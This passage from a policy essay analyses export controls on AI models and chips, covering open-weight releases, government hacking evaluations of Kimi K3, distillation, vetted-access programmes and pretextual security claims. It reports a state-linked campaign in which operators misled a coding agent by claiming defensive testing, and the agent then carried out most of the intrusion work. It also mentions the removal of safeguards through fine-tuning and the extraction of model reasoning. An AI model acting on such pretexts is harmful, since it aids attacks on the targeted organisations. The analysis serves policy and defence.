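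BIS proposed its own version in May 2015 and gave the public two months to comment. The Verge reported that the security world responded angrily. Defenders often have to share samples of an attack with colleagues abroad within hours, and Yang writes that they feared the rule would restrict this sharing. BIS did not put the proposal into force. American negotiators went back to Wassenaar to change the text, with Moussouris among their technical experts.

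In December 2017, Wassenaar members exempted cross-border sharing to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to security incidents. Virus Bulletin welcomed the change in *Vulnerability disclosure and botnet takedown not to be hindered by Wassenaar Arrangement* (2017). It had worried that the old wording could seriously hinder both disclosure and the fight against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The control on surveillance products remained. Governments kept the original aim but narrowed the scope, so objections from defenders do not always mean that a control should be repealed.

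The repair took four years, compared with 18 days for the Anthropic order. But the BIS proposal had never taken effect, so American researchers could keep working while BIS reconsidered it, whereas users of Fable and Mythos had to wait for officials to change their minds.

The two exemptions also work differently. Wassenaar's exemption covers an activity, so a lone researcher can use it as easily as a large company. Lutnick's second letter covered a list of approved organisations, which is simpler to check but leaves out small hospitals and volunteer programmers. An exemption for defensive activity would be harder to apply to an AI model. A researcher who emails a foreign company knows why they are doing it and is legally responsible if they lie. A model's provider sees only a request to examine some code, which could come from the code's owner or a thief. To spare defenders without helping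 attackers, the provider has to find out who its customers are.

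## Can published weights be controlled, and can vetted access do better?

A company that hosts a model can try to find out who its customers are. A developer that publishes a model's weights lets strangers run it on their own machines, so the developer cannot see how they use it, refuse a request or take the copies back. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also remove the safeguards by fine-tuning the model (training it a little further on new examples). Any limit on the weights themselves must therefore take effect before release.

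A 2025 espionage campaign illustrates the difference. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in September Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent against about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The operators had told the model that it was doing defensive testing, and it carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. A few of the break-ins succeeded, so hosting the model did not prevent the attack, but it did let Anthropic detect it. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own servers, no provider would have been able to do so.

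Some control remains after a model's weights are published, because the largest models need expensive hardware and many people rent access to a copy from a cloud company, which can refuse them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, therefore thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) likewise holds that the firms providing access are often best placed to act. These firms can hinder casual misuse, but not misuse by a state or criminal group with its own chips.

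### The encryption precedent

Until the end of 1996, the United States kept strong encryption on its munitions list, so companies needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad. Officials judged strength mainly by the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. From 1992, companies could fairly easily export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French student found one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, mostly with ordinary workstations. In early 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley broke another in three and a half hours.

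Strong encryption had spread abroad regardless. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 foreign countries.

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council report, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, even though it would hamper some police and intelligence work. It recommended relaxing export controls step by step without abolishing them, starting with 56-bit products. At the end of that year, the government moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export control list and allowed 56-bit exports by companies that promised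 to add a way to recover keys. In 1998, a machine that cost less than $250,000 broke a 56-bit key within three days.

Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish its source code without a licence. A federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999, finding that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the ruling so that a larger panel of judges could rehear the case, but they never did because the government changed the rules in January 2000. Companies could now sell encryption of any strength to most private buyers abroad after a single technical review, and programmers could publish source code if they notified the government.

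In 2015, long after the policy ended, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export-grade keys, which let attackers downgrade and then break connections that users thought were secure.

### What carries over to weights

Weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, though the file is much bigger. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. That fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes about three hours to send over a one-gigabit connection. Foreign developers also publish capable models, and defenders need the technology as much as attackers do.

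The constitutional question is also open. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway. Bernstein's argument that source code is speech may be weaker for weights, because people read source code to learn how a program works, and nobody can read trillions of numbers that way.

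The biggest difference between leading AI models and encryption software is the cost of production. One skilled programmer could write PGP from published mathematics, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Only a few companies can do that, and a government can find them before they publish anything. Restricting models before release is therefore far more practical than restricting encryption was, at least for developers within the government's reach.

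Running a large model is expensive too, but much less so. Holding Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes takes 18 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $720,000 at $40,000 each, whereas PGP ran on a home computer. Renting the chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $1,300 a day. These costs may deter a teenager, but not an organised gang. The chips' combined processing performance is only about 2% of the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access.

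Weights also become outdated faster than encryption methods. A good encryption method can remain secure for decades, so delaying its spread by six months achieves little. The same delay for a model that is good at hacking could give defenders time to find and patch the flaws it would exploit. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore strong evidence against trying to contain weights permanently, but weaker evidence against a short delay.

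### The control that exempted open weights

CEPA described early signs that officials would base controls on models' computing power, and asked how they could restrict open-source software. The Bureau of Industry and Security left such software out of its January 2025 rule. The rule's new control, classification number 4E091, covered only the unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more.

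BIS chose that figure because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. It expected the next generation to considerably lower the barriers to serious attacks. A single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of such a model, so officials would refuse licences by default for most of the world. Companies based in the United States' 18 close partners could receive weights without a licence if they met security conditions.

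The rule was less disruptive than the June 2026 order in two respects. BIS placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or programming interface. It also exempted the foreign employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country from the deemed-export rule, so American developers could keep their research teams.

The exemption for open weights had a legal basis, since published software and technology fall outside the export regulations, as the National Law Review explains. BIS also argued that the benefits to small companies, independent safety researchers and defenders outweighed the risks "for now". It knew of no open-weight model trained above the threshold, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones.

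*The Open-Weight Paradox*, a forum post, argues that the exemption undermined the controls. Oddly, under the rule, an American developer would have needed a licence, which officials would normally refuse, to send its weights to a hospital in India, but none to publish them for everyone, including China's military. But a developer that publishes its best model gives away much of what it could sell, so few would do it just to avoid a licence. The exemption made sense as long as the best open models posed little extra danger.

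BIS also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, because there would be little reason to steal it. The rule therefore took account of foreign availability, since it would cover fewer closed models whenever a developer anywhere published a stronger open one. But BIS measured power by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, so the rule would have exempted a closed model that was weaker overall than the best open one but far better at breaking into computers.

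Commerce abandoned the rule as "ill-conceived and counterproductive" before companies had to comply, so nobody knows from experience whether the control would have kept weights out of the wrong hands. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found a year later that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement abandoning it was also a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster reports that the government removed the control, 4E091, in November 2026.

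### Marginal risk and the Kimi K3 test

Marginal risk is the danger a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. To estimate it, an analyst picks an attacker and a kind of harm, works out what that attacker can already do and how well current defences cope, then measures what the new model adds. Without this comparison, almost any useful technology would look too dangerous to publish, because criminals also use search engines and textbooks.

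Moonshot AI launched a hosted version of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking skills. The first test was ExploitBench, the set of V8 flaws on which Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code. The test also gives credit for earlier stages of an attack, and Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

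The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the leading American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models did so six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

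The marginal risk depends on the attacker. A criminal with only open models would gain eight percentage points on the first test, six steps on the second and some chance of finishing. An attacker who already knows how to get past a closed model's safeguards would gain little except privacy. A state with skilled hackers would probably save labour but gain few new abilities.

One success in ten trials matters because attackers can try again. If the true success rate is 10% and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). However, ten trials are too few to establish that rate, and the result is compatible with anything from under 1% to about 45%. Real networks are also harder to attack repeatedly than the simulation, which had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contained a deliberate path to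 the target. CAISI and its British partner therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

In this comparison, the closed models' scores overstate the help an ordinary customer would get, because the testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is also based on ExploitBench alone and has a wide margin of error.

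On this evidence, publishing Kimi K3's weights would add a modest danger, mainly to small organisations with poor security. The hosted version already helped with attacks, so publishing the weights would remove fewer protections than publishing those of a well-guarded model. Its developer would mainly lose the ability to monitor users and withdraw the model.

Judging each release only by its marginal risk can hide a large cumulative increase. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 of the network attack, and Kimi K3 reached step 17. If the next two open models each added six more steps, they would reach steps 23 and 29, and the second would match today's best closed models. Each release would look like a small advance on the one before, but attackers would end up with a model that could carry out nearly the whole attack. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by also comparing every model with a fixed level of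 danger, such as completing the attack in most attempts.

Measured against that fixed level, marginal risk changes as open models approach closed ones. An open model far below the level adds little danger. The first one to cross it adds a great deal, because it gives everyone an ability that only a few companies had controlled. After that, a second open model of similar skill adds almost nothing, and the safeguards on equally capable closed models protect much less. A government that wants to act on marginal risk must therefore be ready before the first open model crosses the level.

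### When a limit at home protects nothing

If the United States forbade its developers to publish models above a certain ability, the ban would withhold from attackers only what they could not download elsewhere. That would be nothing if a Chinese developer had already published an equally good model, or about six months' worth of progress if the American model were six months ahead of every foreign open model. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by six to seven months on hacking, so American developers could publish a somewhat weaker model with little added risk, but publishing their best one would give attackers considerably more hacking ability than they can already download.

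A ban on publishing weights can do harm even if it protects nothing. Just Security argues that ending American open-weight releases would probably not slow China and would steer users around the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot train a leading model themselves, and many do not want to depend entirely on a company that can cut off their access.

In 2026 some American officials wanted to act against Chinese open models instead. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the government had not put the developers on the Entity List by mid-October. Stopping Americans from downloading these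 models would do nothing about attackers abroad. It might address another worry, such as hidden flaws in software the government uses, but limiting official purchases would do that with much less disruption.

Ordinary export licensing works poorly for open models because a developer would have to check everyone who downloads the file. Just Security warns that such licensing would destroy open access while doing little to prevent domestic misuse, and recommends judging each model separately. Tech Policy Press also opposes a ban, but sees no reason to exempt open models from duties to reduce foreseeable risks.

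Moonshot's schedule shows how such a duty might work. The company hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before the planned release of the weights, which gave two government institutes time to publish test results before that date. They had no power to delay the release, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. A law could require American developers to allow a similar period and let officials postpone publication if a model crossed a danger threshold that no available open model had reached. The law would not bind Moonshot, so the postponement should end once a foreign model of equal ability appears.

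### Copying a model by questioning it

Even if a developer keeps its weights secret, another developer can copy some of the model's capabilities through distillation, which means training a new model to imitate the original's answers. Companies legitimately distill their own models, for example to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

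Distillation can carry a closed model's abilities into an open one, because a developer can publish the weights of the imitation. The January 2025 control left this route open, since it restricted the transfer of weights but not the querying of models. But an imitation is rarely a full copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so much weaker at hacking. One plausible reason is that a closed model whose safeguards block hacking requests produces few answers for an imitator to learn from. If so, safeguards on a hosted model can limit both what its customers do and what later open models learn.

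In October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its models. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic responded by stopping users from altering conversation history, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning, and by separating its models more strictly from one another.

An imitator can get around limits on individual accounts by spreading its questions across many of them. Collecting 10 million answers would take 27 years with one account asking 1,000 questions a day, but only ten days with 10,000 accounts asking 100 a day, and each of those accounts would look like an ordinary busy customer. To detect this, the provider has to discover that the accounts belong together, so distillation, like hacking, gives it a reason to verify who its customers are.

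### Who gets vetted access

Vetted access is a middle course between selling a powerful model to everyone and withholding it. The provider offers the model to selected users, monitors how they use it and can revoke their access. If someone steals a user's password, the provider can close the account, but it cannot take back stolen weights.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) began on April 7 by giving 11 outside launch partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The partners were three cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), two chip designers (Nvidia and Broadcom), two security companies (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike), Cisco, Apple, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations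 that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members based in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each member had to meet the company's security requirements, and a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

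This test directs a scarce tool to where it can protect the most people, but it favours large organisations and widely used software. A town's water company or a volunteer who maintains an obscure program would usually fail it. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the most advanced tools, so the programme's members, about 200 in all, were at most 0.1% of that group. Some of those left out still benefited, because they use software that the members repaired.

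Admitting more users also increases the risk of a leak. If each organisation had a 0.5% chance a year of letting an attacker use its account, 50 organisations would have a 22% chance of at least one such failure in a year, and 200 would have a 63% chance. The early members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, far more than developers could quickly patch, so starting with few members probably hurt defenders less than one might expect from the number of organisations excluded.

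Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, which include Mythos 5.1 and looser safeguards for security work. OpenAI started more broadly in February 2026 with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for whole teams. That gives a lone researcher a better chance of getting access, but verifying people's identity doesn't reveal what they intend to do.

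Providers also exclude customers by location or ownership, as Anthropic does with companies majority-owned from China. Each test makes different mistakes:

| Test | Whom it may wrongly exclude | Whom it may wrongly admit |
|---|---|---|
| Damage if attacked | Small organisations and volunteers | A dishonest employee of a large member |
| Proof of identity | People without accepted documents | An attacker with a clean record |
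| Ownership | Harmless subsidiaries | Companies with hidden owners or large minority stakes |
| Location | Ordinary residents of an excluded country | Anyone who disguises their location |

Providers can reasonably screen large business customers by ownership, because they can ask for company records. That test is useless for someone who signs up with an email address. It is probably best to ask little of people using ordinary features and to require more proof for dangerous abilities or very heavy use. A French accountant would then face few checks, while someone who wanted help writing working attacks would have to explain who they were and whose systems they were testing.

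### Does vetting entrench incumbents?

Critics suspect that vetting protects large companies from competition. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, and they had Mythos six months before Anthropic opened the tiered programme. A smaller rival could not offer its customers the same searches for flaws. Tech Jack Solutions complained that the membership criteria were opaque, so outsiders could not judge whether they were fair, and that excluded security teams had no published way to join.

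AI developers also gain if customers and governments come to believe that only a few trusted companies can manage access to dangerous models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that developers need enormous investment, and that announcements about their models' dangers can serve as publicity. Strict rules on open weights could also protect leading AI companies from competition. Woodward and Rogoyski recall a leaked Google memo from 2023, which warned that these companies had "no moat" to keep competitors out.

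The companies' interests differ, though. Nvidia and Microsoft are Glasswing partners, yet both signed the letter against broad restrictions on open models. Nvidia sells chips to people who run those models, and Microsoft rents out computing power. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, worries instead that open models discourage investment in better ones. Truth on the Market disputes this and argues for a mix of open and closed models, partly so that defensive tools spread widely.

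Mythos also differed from other models in ways that outsiders could check, since partners confirmed and patched flaws it had found. That supports restricting it at first, but doesn't justify every choice of member or an indefinite restriction. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without adequate safeguards. Once anyone can download a model that matches Mythos on hacking tests, vetting Mythos users will keep little from attackers, while smaller defenders will still have to wait for approval.

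## How can a security reason be told from a pretext?

A pretext is a stated reason that did not drive the decision. Security is an attractive pretext because it brings privileges that other reasons lack. BIS can issue a rule without asking for public comment, judges rarely second-guess the rule, and officials can keep the evidence secret. An official who wants revenue, bargaining power, protection for an industry or revenge on a company therefore has a motive to call a measure a security control. Some critics suspected that a grudge was behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

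*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, sets out securitization theory, which political scientists use to study how security claims work. A speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a state, a people or a way of life. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can set aside the usual rules. The theory explains why security claims are powerful, but not which threats are real. To find that out, someone has to compare the measure with the threat.

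### The H20 and H200 sales

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, citing a risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the government reversed course. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the sales were part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets, and Treasury Secretary Bessent described the control as a "negotiating chip". In August President Trump called the H20 obsolete and said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of its Chinese revenue from the chip before settling for 15%. Later that month Nvidia said officials expected the money but had published no rule requiring it.

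The H200 is far more powerful. After meeting President Xi Jinping in late 2025, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it, and Reuters reports that the January 2026 change in licensing policy followed months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Besides the conditions on American supply, volume and testing, the Bureau of Industry and Security required buyers to screen remote users and required license applicants to list any such users from China, Russia and six other places. It also capped memory speed, which the older chip score did not include. The bureau said these conditions would keep China's computing power from exceeding American capability or supply.

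The policy came with a 25% duty on the chips. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to bring chips bound for China into the United States, where the government could tax them. The January rule encouraged that route by giving case-by-case review to chips exported from the United States to China. Chips shipped to China from any other country still faced a presumption of denial, even if the buyer was the same.

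BIS had a security reason for the detour, since it wanted an independent laboratory to test the chips in the United States. But the laboratory only has to test a sample and confirm the chips' specifications, which an American laboratory could presumably do in Taiwan, so the duty explains the detour better. Collecting the duty when the chips arrive also avoids, at least in form, the constitutional ban on taxing exports that had cast doubt on the H20 arrangement.

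Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS then approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). If all the approved chips were as powerful as the H200, they would match Huawei's entire projected output for 2026. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who say that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals.

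Few of the chips seem to have reached Chinese data centres. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. That figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $40,000 each, the chips would be worth $24 billion, ten times the licensed sales to China that Nvidia reported for its latest quarter.

### Does a price disprove a security purpose?

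Officials who charge for a licence may still have considered security, deciding first that a chip was safe to sell and then asking for a share of the revenue. This was roughly the administration's defence of the H20 deal. Officials argued that the chip was too old to matter and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But if the chip was harmless in August, the administration needed a better explanation for restricting it in April. Giving the Treasury 15% of the revenue would not have reduced any risk the chip posed.

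A charge could improve security by making chips too expensive for some buyers, but a limit on quantity restricts sales more reliably, and the January rule already had one. The duty is also hard to reconcile with the dependence argument. If each sale makes the United States safer by tying a Chinese developer to Nvidia, the government should want more sales and has no security reason to tax them. The government might reply that Chinese companies are so short of chips that they will buy at almost any price, so the duty prevents few sales and raises money for taxpayers.

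The duty raised too little for revenue to be a convincing main motive. If it applied to the full price of the chips Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to October 2026, which totaled $2.4 billion, it raised $600 million. That is more than twice BIS's annual budget, but the federal government collects over $5 trillion a year. The money may have mattered more for defending an unpopular decision to voters.

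A better test is whether officials would have made the same decision without the payment. The approvals are some evidence that Washington was not simply selling permission. BIS approved about 26% of the chips that companies asked to sell, although some of the other applications may have been pending or withdrawn, and Washington continued to ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. A government interested only in the payments would have had reason to approve more chips and to start with the most expensive ones.

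### The Affiliates Rule and rare earths

The second case involves a trade instead of a price. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put a company on the Entity List, the restrictions did not cover its legally separate subsidiaries abroad unless BIS listed them too. A listed company could set up a new firm and buy through it until BIS listed that firm as well. BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), known as the Affiliates Rule, automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Their stakes count together, so holdings of 30% and 20% are enough.

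BIS argued for the rule at length. After consulting the Departments of Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury, it concluded that the old standard was "not sufficient to adequately protect" American security or foreign policy interests. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be below 50%.

The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025 and lasted six weeks. On October 9 China announced broad new controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in products from smartphones to electric cars. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and export risks. Trump and Xi reached a deal on October 30. Bessent said the United States would suspend the rule for a year "in return for the suspension on [China's] rare-earth licensing regime", and China's commerce ministry described the same exchange. China also agreed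 to end investigations of American companies in the chip supply chain, according to a White House fact sheet cited by Lowenkron (2025).

In its Federal Register notice, BIS scheduled the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026. BIS promised to keep evaluating the security interests at stake until then. It expected the suspension to spare companies 245 licence applications.

On September 23, 2026, Bessent announced that the United States and China had extended their trade truce to January 10, 2027, according to ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). On November 9 BIS extended the rule's suspension to the same date. China announced a matching extension for its rare-earth controls that day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). BIS gave no reason for its extension, reported no findings from its evaluation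 and said it had not considered the public's comments on the rule.

The suspension is hard to call a pretext, because Bessent said exactly what the United States was getting in return. The original rule is more open to suspicion, but the dates suggest that officials did not write it in order to trade it away. Its docket number indicates that BIS had opened the file by May 2025, and the Treasury Department had applied the same ownership test to its sanctions for years.

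The rule may have had a real security purpose even though it was traded away. Governments give up weapons they value in arms-control treaties because they value the other side's concessions more. American arms makers need rare-earth magnets, so officials could reasonably accept some diversion through subsidiaries to keep the magnets coming. Bessent said the Chinese controls had threatened supply chains across the West and in Asian democracies. ECRA also allows controls that significantly further foreign policy, so using them to bargain has a stronger legal basis than using them to raise revenue.

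The deal looks worse for the United States when compared with the situation before the Affiliates Rule. China announced its controls ten days after the rule took effect. If they were largely retaliation, the deal only returned both countries to where they had been in late September, with the rare-earth licences that China had introduced in April still in force. The United States would have gained nothing, and China would have learned that it could get an American control suspended. In that case, the rule could have been counterproductive even if the security reason for it was sincere.

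China made the same kind of trade. It justified its October controls on national security grounds, then suspended them as part of the deal. Yet in Ma (2026), *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*, Chinese experts urge Washington to stop using new restrictions as bargaining leverage.

During the suspension, BIS can still add subsidiaries to the Entity List one by one, and its pace could show how seriously it took the threat. If it has listed them at least as fast as before, officials probably do worry about evasion through subsidiaries. If it has mostly stopped, the rule looks more like a bargaining chip.

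The November 2026 rule on remote access is evidence that Washington has not made every control negotiable. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the government issued the rule during the truce, on the day Trump left for a trip on which he expected to meet Xi. A sceptic could reply that the new rule also gives Washington something new to bargain with. This objection will be stronger if officials suspend the rule in the next deal, and weaker if they enforce it while talks continue.

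### Signs of pretext and their limits

Four signs commonly lead people to suspect a pretext, and each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope that does not fit the threat | The June 2026 order barred every foreigner | Officials had to act quickly | Whether they narrowed it once they had time |
| Equal cases treated differently | An H200 sent to China from Taiwan faces likely refusal, but one sent through the United States does not | Officials want to supervise the testing | Whether testing abroad would work as well |
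| Reasons that shift | Officials cited a supercomputer risk for the H20, then called the chip obsolete | The facts changed | A dated assessment of what changed |
| Willingness to sell the exception | The government sought 15% of H20 revenue | Officials had already judged the chip safe | Whether they refuse other sales at any price |

The 25% duty on the H200 is another example of poor fit. Trump imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. But the duty exempted chips for American data centres and applied to chips that would soon leave for China. It is hard to see how chips passing through the country threaten national security more than chips that stay.

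The January rule also treated the same Chinese company differently depending on where it would use the chips. BIS would consider an application case by case if Tencent wanted H200s for a data centre in China, but would presume denial if a Tencent subsidiary wanted them for Singapore, which American inspectors can visit more easily. BIS may have wanted to stop Chinese companies from expanding abroad, or it may have written the rule just to carry out a deal about sales to China.

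Some apparent contradictions are weaker evidence of pretext than they seem. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that both are on the Pentagon's list of companies allegedly backed by China's military, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. But Inquisitr notes that some buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The list itself does not ban exports, and a licensing officer has to judge a particular sale, not the company's general ties. The approvals are still hard to reconcile with the Bucy task force's warning against relying on a buyer's promise of civilian use.

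A sign of pretext is useful only if it is more common among pretexts than among sincere decisions. Suppose officials change their stated reason in 60% of pretexts and 30% of sincere decisions. Someone who began with even odds should put the chance of a pretext at two in three after seeing the reason change. A second sign with the same ratio would raise that chance to four in five, but only if the two signs were independent. They often aren't, because a rushed decision can produce a badly drawn scope, unequal treatment and changing explanations.

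Officials usually have several motives, and a selfish one does not make a control fail. A chip ban keeps the same number of chips from an adversary whether a minister supports it purely for security or to please a domestic chipmaker. A critic who exposes a selfish motive therefore still has to show what the control does.

Motives help predict how long a control will last. Suppose a ban would protect security for five years if officials kept it, but each year from the second on, there is a one-in-three chance that they trade it away. Its expected life is then 1 + 0.67 + 0.44 + 0.30 + 0.20, or about 2.6 years, so it gives roughly half the protection. An ally such as the Netherlands also has less reason to make ASML give up sales for security if Washington permits comparable American sales in return for a payment.

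### What courts and trade panels can test

American courts can reject a pretext when Congress lets them review the decision normally. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because it found the department's stated reason contrived. The department said it wanted the answers to help enforce voting rights law, but its records showed that the secretary had decided to add the question before looking for a justification.

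That case depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people usually challenge federal agencies. ECRA exempts export controls from most of it. *FedEx v. Department of Commerce*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2022, shows how little court review remains. Commerce claimed it could penalise a delivery company for carrying a forbidden export even if the company did not know what was in the package. FedEx argued that ECRA gave Commerce no such power, and the court ruled for Commerce. Without ordinary review, FedEx had to show that Commerce had clearly defied a specific limit set by Congress, not just that Commerce's reading of the statute was debatable.

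FedEx did not accuse Commerce of acting on a pretext, but the ruling makes such an accusation hard to win. A plaintiff would have to show that the hidden motive violated a clear statutory command, probably without access to the department's internal records. Constitutional claims remain possible, and Anthropic's August 2026 victory over the Pentagon shows that an accusation of retaliation can succeed under other laws. The H20 arrangement raises another problem because Nvidia, the company best placed to challenge the payment, wanted the sales.

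In 2021 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from putting the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier version of its list of Chinese military companies. The evidence was mostly Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and a state award to its founder, and the judge found that it did not support calling Xiaomi a military company. The judge could decide this through ordinary review, by comparing the officials' evidence with the definition in the law, without having to decide what had motivated them.

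International trade law has a more explicit test. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules let a member take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another emergency in international relations. Russia relied on this exception after Ukraine complained about Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory by road and rail. Russia argued that the WTO had no power to review its decision, and the United States supported that view.

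In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the WTO panel decided for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that the conflict with Ukraine since 2014 qualified. It let Russia define its own essential security interests, but only in good faith, so a country could not relabel an ordinary trade interest as security. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the country has to explain the interest at stake. The measure must also have a plausible link to the emergency. Russia's restrictions passed because they were closely connected to the conflict.

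Crude pretexts would fail the panel's test. In 2022 another panel ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs, which also rested on section 232, because it did not accept that the situation was an emergency in international relations. The security case for the chip controls would be harder to dismiss as implausible, since advanced chips have obvious military uses. Washington might have more difficulty showing that its rivalry with China is an emergency and not just strong competition.

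The test is deliberately mild, though. A measure need only plausibly protect security, so a control with mixed motives can pass. The test also has little force against the United States, which maintains that each country judges its own security. It appealed the steel ruling to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has not had enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so the ruling never took effect. China opened a WTO dispute over the chip controls in December 2022, but the dispute does not appear to have led to a ruling.

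### Who gains from each argument

Companies, like officials, may present a private interest as a security concern. Nvidia earns more if Washington permits sales to China. In April 2026 Huang said that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He resigned in November after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, the cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia then set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy. These facts don't refute the argument that lost sales help Huawei, but they are a good reason to check it against evidence from sources other than Nvidia.

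AI companies can also gain from controls. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, who would be weaker with fewer chips. Amodei's proposal to let the government block dangerous releases would apply to Anthropic too, which counts in the proposal's favour. But a large company can afford outside assessments more easily than a new one, so a rule that costs Anthropic money might still protect it from competition.

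Think tanks' funders have their own interests. ITIF receives money from technology companies. CSET began in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, later invested in Anthropic. The date and details of a recommendation can show how much such ties matter. CSET recommended strict controls on chipmaking equipment in 2020, before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have done so to benefit Anthropic. ITIF supported limits on the same equipment while admitting that American toolmakers would lose sales.

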